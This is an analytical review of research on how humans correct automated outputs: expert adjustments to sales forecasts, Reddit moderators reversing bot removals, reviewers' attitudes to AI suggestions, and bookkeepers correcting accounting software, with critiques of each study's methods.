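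Some managers may also have forecast too high on purpose, because running out of a drug is usually worse than storing too much of it. In *Evaluating Econometric Models and Expert Intuition*, a doctoral thesis about the same company, Legerstee (2012) found substantial evidence that the experts treated forecasting too low as a worse mistake than forecasting too high. A manager who thinks this way would be expected to add something to the model's forecast every month. Whether this is a correction habit or good planning depends on whether headquarters wanted the most likely sales figure or a safe amount to produce.

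### The right direction but the wrong size

A better test compares each adjustment with the change that the forecast turned out to need. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, did this for 774 of the company's products with complete records. They calculated:

adjustment ratio = (expert's forecast − model's forecast) ÷ (actual sales − model's forecast)

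This ratio is the correction divided by the needed change (c ÷ e in the variance model) for a single forecast. A ratio of 1 corrects the forecast exactly, and any ratio between 0 and 2 improves on the model. A negative ratio means that the expert moved the forecast the wrong way, and a ratio above 2 means that the expert overshot by so much that the model's forecast was closer.

| Adjustment | Ratio | Approximate share | Effect on accuracy |
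|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction, large | Below −1 | 16% | Much worse |
| Wrong direction, small | −1 to 0 | 21% | Worse |
| Right direction, up to the full amount | 0 to 1 | 36% | Better |
| Slight overshoot | 1 to 2 | 13% | Better |
| Large overshoot | 2 to 3 | 5% | Worse |
| Very large overshoot | Above 3 | 9% | Much worse |

About 63% of the 18,192 adjustments were in the right direction. A general habit of raising forecasts can't explain this. The experts adjusted upward 57.8% of the time, so if they had chosen at random which forecasts to raise, they would have been right only 57.8% of the time even if sales had always exceeded the model's forecast. Separate habits for separate products might explain part of it, such as always raising forecasts for products whose sales the model always underestimated. But the experts were probably also responding to the model's errors as they arose.

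Even so, only 49% of the adjustments improved accuracy, and on average the experts' forecasts were 2.1% less accurate than the model's. More than a third of the adjustments were in the wrong direction, and another 14% were in the right direction but much too large.

Franses and Legerstee (2007) found similarly mixed results. They tested whether the experts' contributions helped predict sales beyond what the model's forecast already predicted. The contributions were clearly useful in 85 of 171 combinations of country and category and clearly misleading in only 12. Yet the experts' final forecasts were less accurate than the model's, both on average and in the median combination.

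These findings are compatible if the experts knew something useful but gave it too much weight. *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2010) concludes that this is what happened. *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) adds that the experts overweighted their adjustments more at the forecast horizon that mattered most to them. Accuracy improved when the researchers reduced the weight on the adjustments, as in the earlier worked example where an organization applied only part of each correction.

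Forecasters elsewhere also seem able to tell which forecasts need changing. In company studies from the 1980s, cited by Petropoulos and colleagues, Mathews and Diamantopoulos found that forecasters were more likely to adjust the forecasts that would otherwise have had the largest errors. The adjustments could improve accuracy in those companies.

### After a large mistake

People who correct a model's errors should presumably also learn from their own. Petropoulos and colleagues define a "big loss" as an adjustment with a ratio below −1 or above 3, which means the adjusted forecast's error was more than twice the model's. About a quarter of all adjustments were big losses. The researchers expected experts to overreact to these, so that someone who had forecast far too high one month would cut the next forecast too much.

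The experts in the study tended to repeat the mistake. After a big loss, the odds that an expert's next adjustment would go in the direction suggested by the last error were 57% lower than after other adjustments. Of the adjustments made right after a big loss, 33% were also big losses, compared with 23% of the rest. Forecasts made after a big loss were 14.2% less accurate than the model's, while the others were 1.7% more accurate.

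Petropoulos and colleagues think the experts were probably acting on unreliable information, or misreading what they had, and kept doing so after it had led to losses. An expert could instead have known about a coming event, such as a large order, and got the month wrong. The model would then make an unusually large error when the order arrived, but its errors after two big losses in a row were smaller than usual. Petropoulos and colleagues also found no sign that experts were expecting an exceptional month to be balanced by an opposite one.

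Alternatively, the big losses may not have changed the experts' behavior. After a big loss, the error always points the opposite way from the adjustment, so an expert who keeps adjusting in the same direction will go against the error. Big losses are also most likely where the model was nearly right, because even a modest adjustment is then large compared with the model's error. A manager who adds 20% every month to a product that the model forecasts well will therefore have one big loss after another. If so, the big losses mainly show which experts already had a habit of adjusting certain products and kept doing so after their mistakes.

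Even the adjustments experts made after big losses contained some information. When the researchers averaged each of the resulting forecasts with the model's, these forecasts went from 14.2% less accurate than the model's to 3.5% more accurate. With the experts' other forecasts left unchanged, this made their forecasts as a whole 1.9% more accurate than the model's. Discarding these adjustments instead would have produced a smaller gain of 1.1%.

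### Does adjusting more make forecasts worse?

Franses and Legerstee's 2011 paper on forecast quality reports that larger gaps between the expert's and the model's forecasts went with larger expert errors. When a few extreme cases were left out, the expert's average error was about 8% larger where the average gap was 10% larger. But this would happen even with very skilled experts, because when a product's sales vary a lot, the expert and the model will disagree more and both will make larger errors.

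Their 2007 paper partly addresses this problem by comparing the expert's error with the model's error on the same products. Larger adjustments were still associated with worse results relative to the model, although some very large ones seemed to help. Persistence did not predict relative accuracy, though we would expect the experts with the most persistent gaps to do worse if those gaps were mostly a harmful habit.

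A 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues seems to point the other way. As Franses and Legerstee summarize it, large adjustments to the model's forecasts improved accuracy, while over-optimistic ones reduced it. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, one organization in the study adjusted 91% of its forecasts, about the same share as the drug company's experts.

One plausible explanation is that people usually make large changes only for a specific reason, such as a planned promotion, but make small ones just because a number looks wrong. Large adjustments would then help when they are occasional and well informed, and hurt when someone makes them all the time. Consistent with this, forecasts with very large adjustments were about as accurate as the model's if the previous month's adjustment had not been a big loss, but 33% less accurate if it had.

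#### Economists' forecasts

Franses and Welz (2020), in *Does More Expert Adjustment Associate with Less Accurate Professional Forecasts?*, looked for the same relationship among professional forecasters of growth, inflation and unemployment. These forecasters publish only their final figures, so the researchers had to infer the adjustments. They assumed that each forecaster runs a model once a year, which would make any other monthly change in the forecast an adjustment. They also assumed that adjustments follow a simple pattern:

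this month's adjustment = ρ × last month's adjustment + a new shock

Here ρ is the persistence of an adjustment, from 0 (none of it carries over) to 1 (all of it does). Under these assumptions, the correlation between one monthly change in the forecast and the next is −(1 − ρ) ÷ 2. For example, a correlation of −0.2 implies a persistence of 0.6.

Larger shocks were associated with less accurate forecasts of US economic growth for 9 of 11 forecasters. In other countries and the eurozone, this was true for 66 of 84 forecasters of growth but only 10 of 51 forecasters of unemployment. Persistence was rarely related to accuracy. Among the 84 growth forecasters, it was associated with larger errors for 3 and smaller errors for 10.

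This is weak evidence that adjustment harms accuracy. An unexpected recession will make forecasters revise their figures a lot and make their earlier figures badly wrong. Years with large revisions would therefore have large errors even if every revision improved the forecast. And if forecasters run their models more than once a year, some of what the study counts as adjustment came from the model.

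#### Experts who beat the model

Adjusting nearly every forecast can also work well. According to Legerstee's thesis, experts at the CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau, change almost every figure that its large economic model produces. *One model and various experts* (Franses, Kranendonk and Lanser, 2011) found that these changes removed the model's bias and made the forecasts far more accurate, especially at short range.

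Some of the drug company's managers did well too. *Expert opinion versus expertise in forecasting* (Franses, McAleer and Legerstee, 2009) compared three of them with the model. Each expert's median error was smaller than the model's: 170 against 452, 408 against 444, and 126 against 131. The first expert gave the model's forecast almost no weight once the analysis allowed for recent sales and past errors, and last month's adjustment had no clear effect on this month's. So an expert can ignore a model and still improve on it, at least if the model uses only past sales. Three experts are too few to generalize from, and the paper used medians instead of means because of occasional very large errors, which a median hides.

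### The same weight for every forecast

Besides overweighting their own views, forecasters can fail to adjust the model's weight from case to case, even when that weight is right on average. If the 22 experts who ignored the model did so every month, they are an extreme example of this failure to adjust, because their weight on the model was always zero.

In a hypothetical example of how this reduces accuracy, a manager always chooses the number halfway between the model's forecast and their own. The errors of the two forecasts are unrelated and average zero. In an ordinary month, the mean squared error is 100 for the model's forecast and 400 for the manager's. In a month with a promotion missing from the model's data, the model's rises to 1,600 and the manager's stays at 400.

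| Mean squared error | Ordinary month | Promotion month |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 100 | 1,600 |
| Manager's own forecast | 400 | 400 |
| Halfway between them | 125 | 500 |
| Best weight for that month | 80 | 320 |

The best weight on the manager's own forecast is 20% in an ordinary month and 80% in a promotion month. If both kinds of month are equally common, a manager who always gives it 50% uses the right weight on average. But the combined forecast is worse than the model's in ordinary months and worse than the manager's own in promotion months. The manager corrects the model too much when they have nothing to add and too little when it is badly wrong.

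The manager's adjustments would still pass several tests of error tracking. They would be larger in promotion months, because the two forecasts would be further apart, and would help predict sales. But the manager isn't responding to the fact that the model lacks something important. The weight is a correction habit, even though the adjustments vary in size and direction from month to month.

This habit becomes more harmful as models improve. If a better model has an error of 25 in ordinary months instead of 100, going halfway produces an error of about 106, more than four times the model's own. The drug company's software used only past sales, so the managers must often have had relevant information that it lacked. With a model that also uses prices and planned promotions, a manager would have fewer good reasons to depart from the forecast.

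It isn't clear how many of the company's managers behaved like this. The published results mostly describe average relationships over many months, and they can't show whether a particular manager gave the model more weight when the manager had nothing to add. To find out, researchers would need to know what private information the manager had each month, which the company did not record.

### Personality and training

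*Biases in judgmental adjustments of statistical forecasts* (Eroglu and Croxton, 2010) found that forecasters' personality and motivation affected three biases in their adjustments: optimism, staying too close to a starting figure, and overreaction. Work locus of control, the extent to which people believe they control what happens to them at work, affected how willing forecasters were to adjust at all, but not these biases. This is some evidence that the willingness to correct and the quality of corrections have partly different causes.

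Neither has to be permanent. Legerstee's thesis describes a natural experiment with 21 of the drug company's experts, who received feedback on their forecasts in September 2007 and attended a training session on how the statistical software worked. Over the next three months, their forecasts were closer to the model's than during the previous year, and substantially more accurate. Those months may also have been easier to forecast, and because the experts received the feedback and the training together, it's hard to say which helped. But the experts may not have known enough about the model to judge when to leave its forecasts alone. In the earlier survey, they had said they would like to learn more about it.

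## Do content moderators fix automated mistakes or apply their own standards?

Moderators do fix many plain mistakes by automated filters. But a large study of their reversals on the discussion site Reddit can't show what share were fixes, partly because it counts whatever the last moderator did as correct. Whether a comment that a filter removed should be restored depends on what the rule means, and no later evidence settles that the way sales figures eventually show whether a forecaster was right to change the model's number.

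### From the filter to the moderator

On large social media platforms, software scans posts and immediately removes those it is most confident break the rules. Trained reviewers decide less certain cases, posts that users report, and appeals, according to *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024). The social network Bluesky divides the work by type of content. Software labels pornography, graphic images and self-harm, while people label rudeness, intolerance and threats, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026).

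Volunteers moderate each of Reddit's communities, which are called subreddits. They can program a bot called AutoModerator to delete every comment that contains certain words, or to report it for review. A moderator who restores a comment the bot removed may therefore be overriding a rule their own team wrote. The team may even have made the list of words too broad on purpose, knowing someone would check the results. Moderators have less patience with false alarms from other people's software. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) mention that they once set up a model to report toxic comments on a subreddit, but the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless ones.

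Some automated mistakes are obvious. One subreddit's filter for a ban on transgender topics removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched "tren". Other cases need interpretation. To decide whether a comment is trolling, moderators have to guess what its writer intended. Calabrese and colleagues assume that a platform's policy gives one right answer for every post, since the platform has to make one decision. On Reddit, moderators both write the rules and interpret them, so a reversal can correct a mistake, express a different reading of the rule, or help settle what the rule will mean from then on.

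### One action in seven

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analyzed five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits, many of them political or controversial. The logs contain 4.3 million removals and approvals of 3.7 million comments by 783 human moderators and 67 bots. The researchers call a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took different actions on it. Disputed cases account for 13.5% of all actions.

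They report that 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a human. In 93% of those, a human approved the comment directly after the bot removed it. They conclude that bots remove too much and that people restore what is acceptable.

The 87% probably describes only the disputes that involved a bot. By the researchers' count, 54% of disputed actions belong to cases with no bot, so bots can hardly have started 87% of all disputes. If so, disputes that began with a bot and ended with a human make up roughly 40% of the total. The 93% mostly reflects the fact that bots usually remove comments, because when a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time, and a case with a removal counts as disputed only if someone also approved the comment.

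Many of these reversals may be routine. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because their whole thread was under review. If moderators take down a discussion while they read it and then put it back, the log will show a long run of removals and approvals even though nobody made a mistake. According to a message in the logs, one bot was filtering all comments by default. In a community that works this way, a bot removal followed by a human approval is the normal process for publishing a comment.

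### Whoever acts last is right

Alipour and colleagues treat the last action on each comment as the correct one because it is the decision that remained in force. This is a sensible way to record what a community decided, but as a measure of error it makes any human who acts last right by definition, just as an overseer's response is perfect when judged against their own final version.

Suppose a filter removes 1,000 comments, 200 of which break no rule. One moderator reads them all and restores those 200. Another restores every fifth comment without reading them, which brings back 40 allowed comments and 160 that break the rules. Both moderators leave the same record of 200 bot removals followed by human approvals. If we treat the last action as correct, both appear to have corrected 200 errors and made none.

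Moderators often disagree with other moderators' final decisions and with each other. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier studies in which moderators judged comments that had already appeared on large discussion subreddits. Their judgments differed from the real outcome 28% of the time in the first study and 26% in the second. When two moderators judged the same comment, they disagreed 23% of the time in the first study and 13% in the second.

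When nobody reverses a moderator's decision, the other moderators may not have seen it. Most of the eight moderators whom Koshy and colleagues interviewed thought disagreements were rare in their communities. But one, from the debating forum r/ChangeMyView, said the rest of the team seldom finds out what a colleague has decided. Another said the team tries to back up its moderators' decisions even when it might disagree with them.

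#### Do senior moderators know better?

Alipour and colleagues also looked at 11,587 pairs of decisions in which one human moderator reversed another. The moderator who reversed the decision had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average (margin of error about 14 days). The researchers see this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues.

That may be true, but the gap would also appear if senior moderators checked newcomers' work more often than newcomers checked theirs. One moderator in the *Venire* interviews audits new colleagues this way. A senior moderator who does this will make most of the reversals, whether they are catching mistakes or imposing a personal standard. Newcomers may also hesitate to reverse someone who has been there longer. The 51-day difference is also small among people whose start dates range from 2012 to 2025. The result is good evidence of who tends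 to make the final decision, but weak evidence that their decision is the right one.

### Would lenient moderators leave the same log?

Human moderators who were simply more lenient than the bots would also restore many of the comments that bots remove. They would often be right to do so, even without distinguishing these comments from real hate speech, because automated systems flag a lot of harmless material. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a study of automated detection on Twitter, an average of 38% of the tweets that scored highest for hate were merely offensive and did not target a protected group.

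Two findings from Reddit suggest that the moderators were doing more than this. First, disputes were concentrated in certain kinds of cases. Among comments with a usable reason in the log, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones, while formatting violations and spam were more common among the undisputed. Bots can check a comment's length or recognize a spam link fairly reliably, so moderators seem to have left the more accurate filters alone. They may also care less about formatting. Only about 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments had a usable reason, and some of these disputes were between humans.

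The researchers also trained a language model to predict from a comment's text alone whether it would end up approved or removed. The model was most accurate for disputes involving a bot, less accurate for undisputed comments that only humans had handled, and least accurate for disputes between humans. Moderators' decisions about the bots' removals must have depended on what the comments said, because the text would have been little help if moderators had restored comments at random. But the model learned to predict what moderators do, so it would predict decisions based on a shared bias just as well as decisions based on a correct reading of the rules.

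Moderators also left some apparent mistakes alone. In subreddits about politics, AutoModerator removed comments for words such as "idiot", including one whose writer described themselves as "scrolling comments like an idiot". Human moderators rarely disputed these removals. They may have agreed with a strict rule or never looked at the removed comments.

#### Mistakes that leave no trace

Humans reversed only a small share of the bots' actions. Bots took about 1.9 million actions, while the disputes involving a bot contain about 267,000 actions by bots and humans combined. Each dispute has at least two actions, so there were at most about 133,000 of these disputes. By this rough count, more than 90% of the bots' actions went unchallenged, and the log doesn't show how many of those were wrong.

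The log contains even less information about violations that the bots missed, because it omits comments that no one acted on. Majumdar and colleagues measured such misses on Bluesky by labeling 4,000 posts themselves, using the platform's own categories. They agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of 1,000 posts it had labeled harmful. They also judged 34.6% of the 1,000 unlabeled posts that most resembled these to be harmful. A study of only the labels that Bluesky later withdrew would include some wrongly labeled posts but none of the harmful posts that Bluesky missed.

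The Reddit logs are also old, because the researchers left out everything after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many of the bots' removals came from simple keyword filters, and a person can tell at a glance that "entrenched" has nothing to do with gender. On a random sample of Bluesky posts, the best of the newer models that Majumdar and colleagues tested scored 0.60 on a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. A better model will probably make fewer absurd mistakes, and moderators may find the remaining ones harder to recognize.

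### Comparing one moderator with another

Alipour and colleagues don't break down their results by moderator, which would help show whether moderators are correcting the bot's mistakes or are simply lenient. If some moderators restore half of the bot removals they see and others restore a tenth, the difference can't come from the bot. Their model of when a language model agrees with human moderators accounts for differences between subreddits but not between individual moderators.

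The logs record who took each action, so someone could count each moderator's reversals. But the count would need to include removals that a moderator reviewed and left in place, which may not appear in the logs. It would also have to account for moderators choosing their own cases, since one who handles appeals will restore more comments than one who hunts for spam. In the fairest comparison, several moderators would judge the same comments without seeing the bot's or their colleagues' decisions, and researchers would check their answers against a separate panel's.

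*Venire*, the system that Koshy and colleagues built, could supply part of this. It predicts which comments a team of moderators will disagree about and recommends sending them to a vote. In the version that most of the interviewed moderators preferred, moderators can't see each other's votes until they have cast their own. A team that used it would build a crossed design over time. Most of the comments in it would be contentious, so the team would need to add some at random to learn how its members handle ordinary ones.

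### How much do people's standards differ?

People who label harmful content for researchers show stable differences in strictness. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, had six annotators decide whether comments were anti-immigrant. In a pilot, all six labeled the same 200 comments. In the main round, the researchers spread 950 comments evenly over every possible group of three annotators. One annotator labeled 34–37% of comments anti-immigrant across the two rounds, while the others labeled 16–29%. Because the annotators saw the same comments in the pilot and an even spread in the main round, the difference must come mostly from the annotator.

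Koshy and colleagues found a weaker sign of stable differences in a much larger dataset, in which 17,280 people had rated the toxicity of 107,620 comments. They tested whether their model could predict which comments would split five raters three to two. When given one comment that split the raters and one that did not, the model correctly identified the split one 74% of the time with the raters' identities and 69% without them. Because the identities improved its predictions, the raters must have differed in lasting ways, but most of what the model could predict came from the comment itself. The model may have had too little data on individual raters, since some had rated as few as 20 comments.

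Much of the disagreement between people may not be stable. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked 16 online workers to label 50 comments as offensive or not, then to label them again two weeks later. Workers matched their own earlier answer 74.4% of the time and another worker's answer 68.3% of the time. By a rough calculation from these figures, lasting differences between people account for only about a fifth of the variation in labels for the same comment, and the rest comes from people answering differently on different occasions. Trained moderators are probably more consistent, because the study used comments that earlier annotators had disagreed about and some of the workers may not have been paying attention. Even so, when one moderator reverses another, the first might have decided differently on another day.

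#### Stricter machines

People and AI also differ in strictness. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine language models on the hate speech scale they had built from human ratings. All nine had a lower threshold for calling a comment hateful than the median human rater. If a platform used one of these models to flag comments and a typical rater to review them, the reviewer would clear many of the flags because of this difference alone, and the resulting log would look much like Reddit's.

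Whether those reversals would be corrections depends on whose threshold the platform's policy is meant to reflect. The gap may shrink as models improve. Across 33 models, more capable ones tended to be less likely to call a comment hateful, with a correlation of 0.52 between capability and severity.

### Tests with a known answer

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide in advance which AI outputs are wrong. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people play the part of users reporting illegal posts under German law. Some saw one legal category recommended by the AI, with a reason. Others saw arguments for and against several categories. When the AI was wrong, those who saw the arguments chose the right category more often. This suggests that how well people correct an AI depends partly on how it presents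 its advice, not just on their own standards. But the participants weren't moderators, and each judged only two illegal posts.

People can also share a bias that doesn't come from the AI. In *Power Echoes* by Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), 50 participants judged real disputes between customers and merchants. Those who worked alone showed five biases in favor of the more powerful side. Others saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had prepared them from real moderators' judgments. The suggestions weakened four of the biases and removed the fifth, but also strengthened one bias and introduced another. An overseer who rejected the suggestions would therefore sometimes have kept a bias that the suggestions could have reduced.

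Calabrese and colleagues ran the most realistic of these experiments, with 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts in three sets of 800. In every set, 90% of the posts broke the rules and 10% did not. One set showed only the posts, one added the rule that each post supposedly broke, and one highlighted the supposedly offending words. In the two sets with explanations, 10% of all the posts broke the rules but came with a wrong explanation.

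The explanations did not significantly change the moderators' accuracy, even on harmless posts or posts with wrong explanations. Calabrese and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study, in which wrong explanations could change online workers' minds. The professional moderators seem to have judged the posts for themselves. In a survey afterwards, 80% of them said they had looked at the stated rule only when in doubt, and 12% said they had ignored it. This independence protects them from the AI's mistakes, but it also means their own standards largely determine what they override.

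Those standards seem to have varied a lot. Without explanations, the moderators' accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%, while confirming every post as a violation would have scored 90%. The least accurate moderator got more than 200 posts wrong. Only about 80 posts in the set were harmless, so at least 130 of those mistakes must have been clearing posts that broke the rules. At least by the researchers' answer key, most of this moderator's mistakes came from being too lenient.

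The answer key may itself be wrong. The researchers made it by adapting online workers' labels to Snapchat's policy, whereas platforms normally treat professional moderators' decisions as correct. The moderator who cleared those posts may have missed hate speech, or those decisions may match Snapchat's definition of it better than the key does.

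## Why do some reviewers correct more, or better, than others?

The Snapchat experiment didn't show why some moderators were so much more accurate than others. Some reviewers may correct more because of a lasting trait such as distrust of AI, and others because of what they have learned or how the task is set up. There is fairly good evidence that distrust makes people readier to correct, but it is less clear that it makes them better at it. A large study of bookkeepers concludes that good reviewing is a trait people have from the start, but its data can't support that conclusion.

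### People who distrust AI

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers in the US checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and the AI's figure for one year and one type of emission, and the worker marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had made up the AI's figures and had experts' answers for every table, so they knew which figures were wrong. Everyone saw the same ten tables. Only the last seven counted toward the results, and four of those came with a wrong AI figure.

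The study defines undercorrection as the share of wrong suggestions a worker accepts, and overcorrection as the share of right suggestions a worker rejects. For Reviewer A in the opening example, undercorrection would be 20% and overcorrection would be 2.2%.

A week or more before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes rejected more suggestions. They overcorrected more and undercorrected less, and were more accurate overall. The differences in accuracy and undercorrection remained after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favorably.

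This doesn't prove that the skeptics were better at recognizing errors. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so a worker who rejected everything would have scored 57%, and one who accepted everything would have scored 43%. The test therefore favored people who reject a lot. The hypothetical reviewers below have the same sensitivity (a *d′* of 0.93) and differ only in how readily they reject suggestions.

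| | Trusting reviewer | Skeptical reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 60% | 70% |
| Right suggestions rejected | 25% | 34% |
| Accuracy when 4 in 7 suggestions are wrong | 66.4% | 68.1% |
| Accuracy when 1 in 10 is wrong | 73.5% | 66.1% |

The skeptic does slightly better in the experiment but would do much worse with a more accurate AI. Beck and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity, so the real skeptics may have differed from the other workers only in how readily they made corrections, or they may also have been better at reading tables. A group that worked without suggestions could have shown whether they were better, but the experiment did not include one.

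In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated, and showed them guidance that supposedly came from an AI or from other people. The guidance was right half the time. The paper's sensitivity measure, *d′*, compares how often a participant agreed with right guidance and with wrong guidance. Among people told the guidance came from an AI, *d′* averaged 0.87, and it was 0.19 lower for each additional point of positive attitude on a five-point scale.

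Attitude to AI did not clearly predict the criterion. Pearson and colleagues interpret their criterion as a tendency to answer "real", but they calculated it from the same agreement rates, so it measures how readily people agreed with the guidance. On this reading, people who liked AI were worse at telling good advice from bad, not just more willing to accept it. That would put them at a disadvantage however accurate the AI was.

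However, participants answered the attitude questions after judging the faces, so noticing the AI's mistakes might have lowered their opinion of AI. The link also appeared on only one of the two attitude scales. It was absent among people who received human guidance, but the researchers did not test whether the link differed between the two groups. Beck and colleagues avoided the timing problem by running their survey first, so their study is better evidence that attitude affects how much people correct. Neither study assigned attitudes at random, though, and people who distrust AI may be more careful in general.

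### When rejecting takes more work

Half of the workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. The extra step led to fewer corrections, so workers missed more of the AI's errors but also made fewer needless changes. Raw accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, but there was no difference in a regression that adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

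Beck and colleagues think some workers accepted suggestions to save effort. This is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain why accuracy held up. Most of the suggestions were wrong, so a general reluctance to reject them would probably have lowered accuracy a little. Perhaps some workers looked up the right value, found that the AI had it, and withdrew their objection. In that case the requirement discouraged some good corrections but also made some workers check.

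The workers who had to write corrections differed from the rest only by chance, but they corrected less. If two offices used review software that differed only in whether reviewers had to write corrections, their override rates would differ, and a manager might wrongly conclude that one office had more skeptical staff.

### The bookkeepers whose corrections didn't last

Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, argue that the best reviewers are those whose confidence matches their accuracy, and that this match is a stable trait. Both work for Docyt, the company whose accounting software they studied. The software assigns each transaction to a category, and a bookkeeper confirms or corrects the category. Over six months, 483 bookkeepers made 541,621 reviews for 1,184 businesses and corrected 29% of the software's outputs.

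Sinha and Pandey counted a correction as right if it "survived", meaning that no other reviewer later reversed it. They analyzed each pairing of a bookkeeper with a client business separately and kept the 3,579 pairs with at least 20 reviews. They also gave each pair a behavioral score out of 100 for reviewing at a moderate speed, seldom revising one's own decisions and behaving consistently. Among bookkeepers who seldom revised their own decisions, they compared two groups:

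| Share of corrections that survived | Pairs | Average behavioral score | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% or more | 1,211 | 70.1 | 99.2% |
| Under 85% | 577 | 76.2 | 5.2% |

The group whose corrections almost never survived had the higher behavioral score. Sinha and Pandey call this group overconfident and conclude that a company can't identify good reviewers from their speed and consistency alone. That conclusion is sensible, since someone who barely looks at the transactions can also be quick and consistent, but the table is weak evidence for it.

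A correction survives if a second reviewer agrees with it or if nobody looks at it again. Bookkeepers typically serve the same clients for months, so many of their corrections may never have had a second reader. A reversed correction wasn't necessarily a mistake, since two bookkeepers may just have different conventions for filing software subscriptions. As with the Reddit logs, this measure treats whoever acts last as right. Sinha and Pandey acknowledge that survival depends on the other reviewers' judgment, but they argue that the gap between 99.2% and 5.2% is too large for this to explain.

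The size of the gap is less impressive than it looks, because the pairs were sorted by survival and then compared on the same measure. Any group selected for survival under 85% will have lower survival than one selected for higher survival. A fairer test would sort the bookkeepers by survival in their first three months and compare their survival over the next three.

#### A group that hardly corrected anything

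The 5.2% is also hard to reconcile with the study's other results. Between 98.5% and 99.4% of corrections survived at every length of service, from the first week with a client to beyond the sixteenth, so other reviewers reversed at most 1.5% of them. If they reversed 94.8% of all the low-survival group's corrections, that group made at most about 1.6% of all corrections, or about four per pair in six months. The average pair made roughly 40.

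So the bookkeepers whom the study calls overconfident probably accepted almost everything the software produced, and some may have corrected nothing. Sinha and Pandey exclude pairs without corrections from a later analysis but don't explain how they treated such pairs in this one. If they recorded the survival of these pairs as zero, that alone could account for most of the 5.2%.

This would also explain the group's high behavioral score. The score's consistency part rewards long runs of the same decision, so a bookkeeper who confirms everything gets full marks for consistency. Such a bookkeeper may be careless, or may have clients whose transactions the software handles well. Checking whether corrections survive can't distinguish the two, because a careless bookkeeper does harm by leaving errors uncorrected.

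#### Flat survival isn't a stable trait

Sinha and Pandey also argue that survival would rise with experience if good reviewing were a learned skill. But survival started at 98.6%, so it had almost no room to rise. They counted experience from a bookkeeper's first review for a particular client, so a veteran who takes on a new client counts as a beginner. A flat average can also hide some reviewers improving while others get worse. They believe the two groups differ from the first week, but they don't report each group's survival by length of service.

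Sinha and Pandey tried to check survival against a different measure of a reviewer's value. For 120 pairs, they estimated how much each pair's labels contributed to the performance of a reconstruction of the accounting model. This contribution was related only to the number of labels, not to survival or any of their other measures of quality. They attribute this to the model learning effectively by majority vote, so that removing one person seldom changes the result. They may be right, but there is still no outside evidence that survival measures good judgment.

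#### What the software calls an error

The same study describes a system that predicts how likely a bookkeeper is to confirm each output, then sends the 20% of transactions least likely to be confirmed to people for review. Sinha and Pandey report that 92.5% of those transactions contained "genuine errors", by which they mean that a bookkeeper had corrected them.

Like the model trained on the Reddit logs, the system predicts what people will do, whether they are fixing errors or following shared habits. Its predictions depend partly on how often bookkeepers have confirmed outputs for each vendor and category. If most bookkeepers routinely recategorize purchases from one supplier, the system will learn to send them those purchases and will count each change as an error found. The 92.5% is therefore evidence that people correct errors only if we already assume that their changes are corrections.

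If the company adopted the system, people would no longer see the other 80% of transactions, which in the study contained 29.1% of bookkeepers' corrections. Nobody would then find out whether accepting those transactions automatically had been a mistake.

### Overrides that hide their own results

Overseers can create the same kind of gap through their own decisions. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of an overseer who learns about a machine only from the cases on which the overseer acts. In its example, a doctor decides whether patients need a biopsy without knowing whether the machine's judgment is better than their own. The doctor finds out whether the machine was right only after a biopsy, so their trust in it changes only in those cases.

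Here is an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a machine better than the doctor would flag 90% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without, while a worse one would flag 70% and 20%. The hospital has the better machine, and the doctor at first does a biopsy whenever the machine recommends one. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have cancer.

Under Bayes' rule, the weight of each result as evidence depends on how much more likely it is with the better machine than with the worse one. On a logarithmic scale, a cancer that the machine flags has a weight of ln(0.9 ÷ 0.7), or +0.25, and a false alarm has a weight of ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2), or −0.69.

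| Patients | Number | Evidence that the machine is better | Does the doctor see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, flagged | 90 | +22.6 | Yes |
| No cancer, flagged | 90 | −62.4 | Yes |
| No cancer, not flagged | 810 | +95.4 | No |
| Cancer, not flagged | 10 | −11.0 | No |

The full set of results favors the better machine by 44.6, but the results the doctor sees count against it by 39.8, because the doctor sees every false alarm and none of the 810 patients whom the machine correctly spared a biopsy. A more careful doctor could learn something from how few patients the machine flags, but the model assumes that the doctor ignores cases without a result.

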